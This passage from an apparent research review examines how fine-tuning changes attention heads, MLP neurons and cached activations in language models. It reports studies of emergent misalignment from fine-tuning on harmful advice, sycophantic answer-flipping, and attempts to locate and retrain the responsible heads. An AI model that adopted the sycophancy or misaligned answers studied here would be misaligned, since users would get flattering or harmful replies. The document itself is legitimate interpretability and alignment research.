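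The 44% refers to internal activity, and the heads' shares can overlap. To test accuracy, the researchers ran a separate swap during generation, exchanging the eight dimensions of the residual stream that best separate the two modes, at every layer but the last. Giving the trained model the original model's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain, and the reverse swap gave the original model half of the gain. Exchanging the eight dimensions in which activity varies most instead removed 22% and transferred 25%. These percentages are rough because they come from two attempts at each of 90 problems. They fit the view that most of the gain came from an ability the model already had.

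### Which weights carry the change

Head outputs can't show where training changed the model, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights between models in *Weight Patching*. They paired base Llama models of 3 to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions and studied instructions such as writing entirely in capitals or using no commas. For each instruction, they found a direction in the residual stream that made the base model more likely to comply when added. They then copied the weights of one head or one MLP neuron from the tuned model into the base model and measured how much this closed the gap between the two models along that direction. For comparison, they also copied the activations of the same components.

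Moving activations between the models mainly identified heads in the middle layers, while moving weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing a few of the top heads badly damaged its ability to write in capitals. Restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of that ability, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads and found that weight patching had directly identified about 35% of them. They infer that early neurons carry the change and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

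The method may undercount heads, because it copies only their query and output matrices and ignores changes to keys and values. It also depends on the direction capturing the behaviour, and the researchers kept only the six kinds of instruction for which it worked well enough. But the result agrees with Gupta and colleagues' experiment, in which the MLPs in the first two layers had a far larger effect than the heads' own weights.

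### Changes written into the prompt

While generating a reply, a model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Loos and Eberle used this cache to test whether fine-tuning changes how a model processes the prompt or how it writes the answer. They fine-tuned three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then had the unmodified model answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

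Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred with the cache. Sycophancy and harmful tendencies did too, though often only when the swap included the last prompt token or the reply itself. One version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of unrelated questions. The unmodified model gave no misaligned answers on its own, but did so for 4.8% of the questions when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Skills such as extracting structured records depended mostly on the weights of the model writing the reply.

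Most of the effect on the answers came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning stores the behaviour at these positions, where later tokens can access it.

How much a fine-tuned model depends on its cache varies with the training. At the standard learning rate, the model trained to reply in German stopped doing so when it used the original cache. At ten times that rate, it still replied in German 64% of the time. Full-scale post-training may therefore rely less on the prompt than these light fine-tunes. Even so, Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that most of the instruction-tuned models they tested became more harmful when they reused their base model's cache.

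### Three harmful fine-tunes and their heads

Training a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then copied head outputs from each one into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far these outputs pushed the original along a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

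They then restored the original model's outputs in each copy's top five heads while it wrote its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Moving the three shared heads' outputs between copies also largely preserved their effect on which of two fixed answers a model preferred. The results cover whole written answers, which makes them more relevant to chat models than most head-level findings, but they come from only nine prompts. As Haseeb and Tahir point out, the heads' outputs also include changes made earlier in the model. The three copies started from the same model, so the shared heads may be ones that already passed on this kind of information.

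### When a base model's heads are a poor guide

The evidence mostly suggests that post-training does not move cue-following in multiple-choice questions to other heads. If it did, heads found in a base model would be a poor guide to the post-trained model. Chen and colleagues found mostly the same opinion heads in the base and post-trained versions of Llama. Gupta and colleagues' evidence is less direct, because they did not patch single heads in base models reading plain text. They instead reset whole attention layers to their uncued output, and the layer with the largest effect was the same before and after post-training in three of five models.

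A list of heads can also be correct but incomplete. For example, the entity-tracking circuit included about a hundred more heads after arithmetic training. Some circuits also move to different heads during fine-tuning.

The weight copies, the attention swaps in Tulu and the weight-patching results all suggest that heads can also stay in place while their inputs change. If so, researchers could use a base model's heads to find where to look in the chat version, but not to predict how strongly it will follow a cue or to tell which weights a developer should change.

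The chat template is a more serious problem, because a search on plain text has no template tokens to patch. The thinking-mode head is an extreme case, since in the experiment it mainly read four tokens that the template inserts.

Researchers can't use a base model to list the heads behind a behaviour it doesn't have. None of these studies compares the heads behind refusing harmful requests in a base model and its chat version. The circuit analyses by Gupta and colleagues also stop at 14 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter comparison, of Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.3, is between two chat models. For refusal, and for any behaviour at that size, researchers would have to run the search on the chat model, using its chat template.

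## Steering and retraining the heads that patching finds

Developers who have found the heads behind a fault may want to correct it by changing only those heads, but patching doesn't show that they are the best place to intervene. Patching measures the effect of outputs that a head already produces on real prompts, while an edit can give any component an output it has never produced. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of agreeing with the user, and head B adds 0 on every prompt, so patching gives B a score of zero. Both heads write to the same residual stream, so a developer could still train B to add −3 and cancel A's contribution.

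### Editing facts where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to the base model GPT-J. They added noise to the subject of each prompt, restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. This form of denoising is called causal tracing. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

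Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Success varied more between facts in these tests, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They attribute this to information building up over many layers, so that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact,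 which isn't necessarily where a change would be most effective.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that some ways of locating facts are more useful than others. It found that fine-tuning the parts of a model that supply a fact made the edit more robust. Edits elsewhere can fail when the question is asked in a different format, and further training can bring the old fact back. Hase and colleagues also scored edits on paraphrased prompts, with results similar to their main ones, but they did not test whether the fact returned after retraining. Location may therefore affect how long an edit lasts even if it doesn't affect whether the edit works at first.

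### Random heads can work as well

Hase and colleagues studied MLP layers. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a similar test on the attention heads of Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used probes to choose the 16 of its 1,024 heads that best separated true answers from false ones.

Adding the average activation difference between true and false answers to these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This comparison favoured the chosen heads because the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe would also get a poor direction. Wang and Veitch removed this advantage by using pairs of true and false answers to train the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets then often did as well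 as the chosen ones, and both came close to training all the layers' output matrices.

They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe. Each edit changed only a single head's output, but its strength could depend on the outputs of every head in that layer, so the edits weren't entirely local. The study also chose heads by probing, so it doesn't show how heads chosen by patching would compare. Still, both this study and the haiku experiment by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, where steering random heads also worked, show that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour comes from.

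### Training only the heads behind apologies

The best case for retraining the heads that patching finds comes from *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, which studied models that give up a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers corrupted the prompts by changing "don't" to "do", then used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the model's preference for apologizing over keeping its answer. About 4% of heads had a notable effect. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages in Llama-2-13B-Chat cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

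They then trained only the leading heads, a method they call pinpoint tuning. The training examples showed an assistant defending correct answers and correcting wrong ones. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same data. The table shows how many initially correct answers each model kept after a challenge, and the change in its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Heads trained | Kept before training | Kept, all weights trained | Kept, heads trained | Maths, all weights | Maths, heads |
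|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 21% | 80% | 80% | −10.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 64 | 19% | 84% | 87% | −8.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 192 | 24% | 86% | 91% | −4.3 points | +1.7 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | 64% | 78% | 85% | −10.2 points | +1.1 points |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 192 | 43% | 89% | 90% | +0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Full fine-tuning did even more damage elsewhere. It cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score on a programming test from 38% to 9%, while pinpoint tuning cut it only to 37%. The Qwen models lost little under either method, and pinpoint tuning's advantage in keeping them from apologising shrank from 17 percentage points at 7 billion parameters to 1 point at 72 billion.

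The share of correct answers kept also overstates how well full fine-tuning worked. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, full fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of first answers from 49% to 34%, so the model had fewer correct answers to lose. After a challenge, its accuracy was 32%, compared with 30% for the original model and 48% for the pinpoint-tuned model.

Most of the benefit of pinpoint tuning, especially the lack of side effects, seems to come from limiting how much of the model changes. Choosing the heads by path patching adds a smaller and more consistent improvement. Training 64 random heads in the same model raised the share of correct answers it kept to 74% on average, which is about four fifths of the gain from the chosen heads. Accuracy after a challenge reached 46%, only 2 points lower than with the chosen heads. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes small updates throughout the network, kept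 80% of correct answers and improved the maths score more than pinpoint tuning did.

The training also transferred poorly to another form of sycophancy. On survey questions about philosophy, politics and language research, Llama-2-13B-Chat matched the user's stated view 83% of the time before training and 81% afterwards, and full fine-tuning did no better.

### Circuits that change during training

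Choosing heads before training assumes that the same heads will still matter once training has changed them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this assumption by repeatedly searching for circuits while they fine-tuned the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks that included arithmetic, logic and judging a sentence's sentiment. At the same time, they trained the models to preserve their answers to general science questions.

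Their circuits consist of individual weight matrices, such as a head's query matrix, and the connections between them. To measure how much a circuit changes, they patch every connection at two points in training and add up the differences:

circuit distance = Σ |effect after − effect before|

The effects are first scaled so that tasks are comparable. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 afterwards, the distance between the two sets is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.

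A second measure, circuit stability, compares circuits at a single point in training. The researchers find a circuit on each of two random samples of the task data, rank the connections by effect and correlate the two rankings.

Attention circuits generally changed more than MLP circuits and were less stable. For arithmetic in Mistral-7B, the circuit distance was about 2.5 times as large for attention as for MLPs. On a pronoun task that the model already did well, the MLP circuits changed slightly more. The distance formula doesn't divide by the number of connections, so attention may score higher partly because it has many more components.

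The researchers then compared fine-tuning all of Mistral-7B with updating only the 800 components in the initial circuit, or only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both partial updates gave better results than full fine-tuning, but the circuit components did no better than the random ones. On arithmetic, across circuits of 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy was 71% to 76% with circuit components and 72% to 75% with random ones.

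They suggest that the initial search misses components the model would have learned to use, and that freezing those components blocks the change. To test this, they fine-tuned the whole model, found its circuit, and then retrained the original model, updating only the components in that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The result supports their explanation, but the procedure isn't practical because it requires first completing the training that the search was meant to guide.

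*Navigating by Old Maps* suggests that locating components works better for factual knowledge, because MLP circuits change less, but its evidence is modest. When the researchers trained a model to forget hazardous biology, it answered 74% of the questions wrongly with located components and 72% with random ones. Hase and colleagues' results on factual edits are another reason for doubt.

### How heads can stay while circuits change

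These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that chat models reuse heads from their base models, such as the opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B, because circuit distance can be large even when the same heads remain the most important. For example, if three heads have effects of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards, their order is the same, but the circuit distance is 0.8. Post-training strengthened the opinion heads in much this way, so a large circuit distance doesn't by itself mean that a behaviour has moved to other heads. Circuit stability can't show whether a behaviour has moved either, because it compares samples of data rather than points in training.

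The tasks and training differ too. Fine-tuning a base model repeatedly on arithmetic may create or reorganise a skill, while ordinary post-training may only affect the situations in which a model uses a skill it already has. Neither result shows what would happen if developers trained a chat model specifically to stop a behaviour.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a more direct test in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models to give the same answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a user's hint. They compared four training methods, each of which matched one thing across the two versions of a question, either the model's written answers, its residual stream, its attention patterns or how often it chose the hinted option. All four made the models follow wrong hints less.

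The heads that carried hints before training still carried most of the remaining errors to the output. Patching them corrected 60% to 91% of these errors, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%. But training had reduced errors mainly through changes outside those heads. For the methods that matched residual streams or attention patterns, copying the trained attention weights from a block of layers before these heads into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers.

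### Correct hints and wrong ones

Heads that pass on a user's opinion do so whether or not the user is right, so weakening them can also make a model ignore good advice. Gupta and colleagues measured this effect by reducing attention to the user's hint to a tenth of its normal level in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed 75% of the increase in wrong answers caused by wrong hints and 76% of the increase in accuracy caused by correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%, respectively.

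Pinpoint tuning could in principle do better, because its training data included wrong answers for the model to correct. But the published accuracies for Llama-2-13B-Chat suggest that the model mostly learned to keep its first answer. Before training, it switched to the right answer on about 41% of the questions it had first got wrong, compared with about 13% afterwards. Some of the original switches were probably lucky guesses, since the model almost always changed its answer when challenged before training, but the trained model did not correct enough other mistakes to make up for losing them.

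The consistency-training methods had the same limitation, even though they could change parts of the model outside the hint-following heads. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and gave it either the correct answer or a different wrong answer as a hint. Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong hints by about the same amount. When they used the known correct answers to choose the training examples, the models kept more of the benefit of correct hints but also resisted wrong ones less.

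Another approach is to reward the model for correct answers, whether the hint in the prompt is right or wrong. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian Wang and colleagues that did this with reinforcement learning, using hints that were correct half the time. The resulting models still performed well when the hint was correct.
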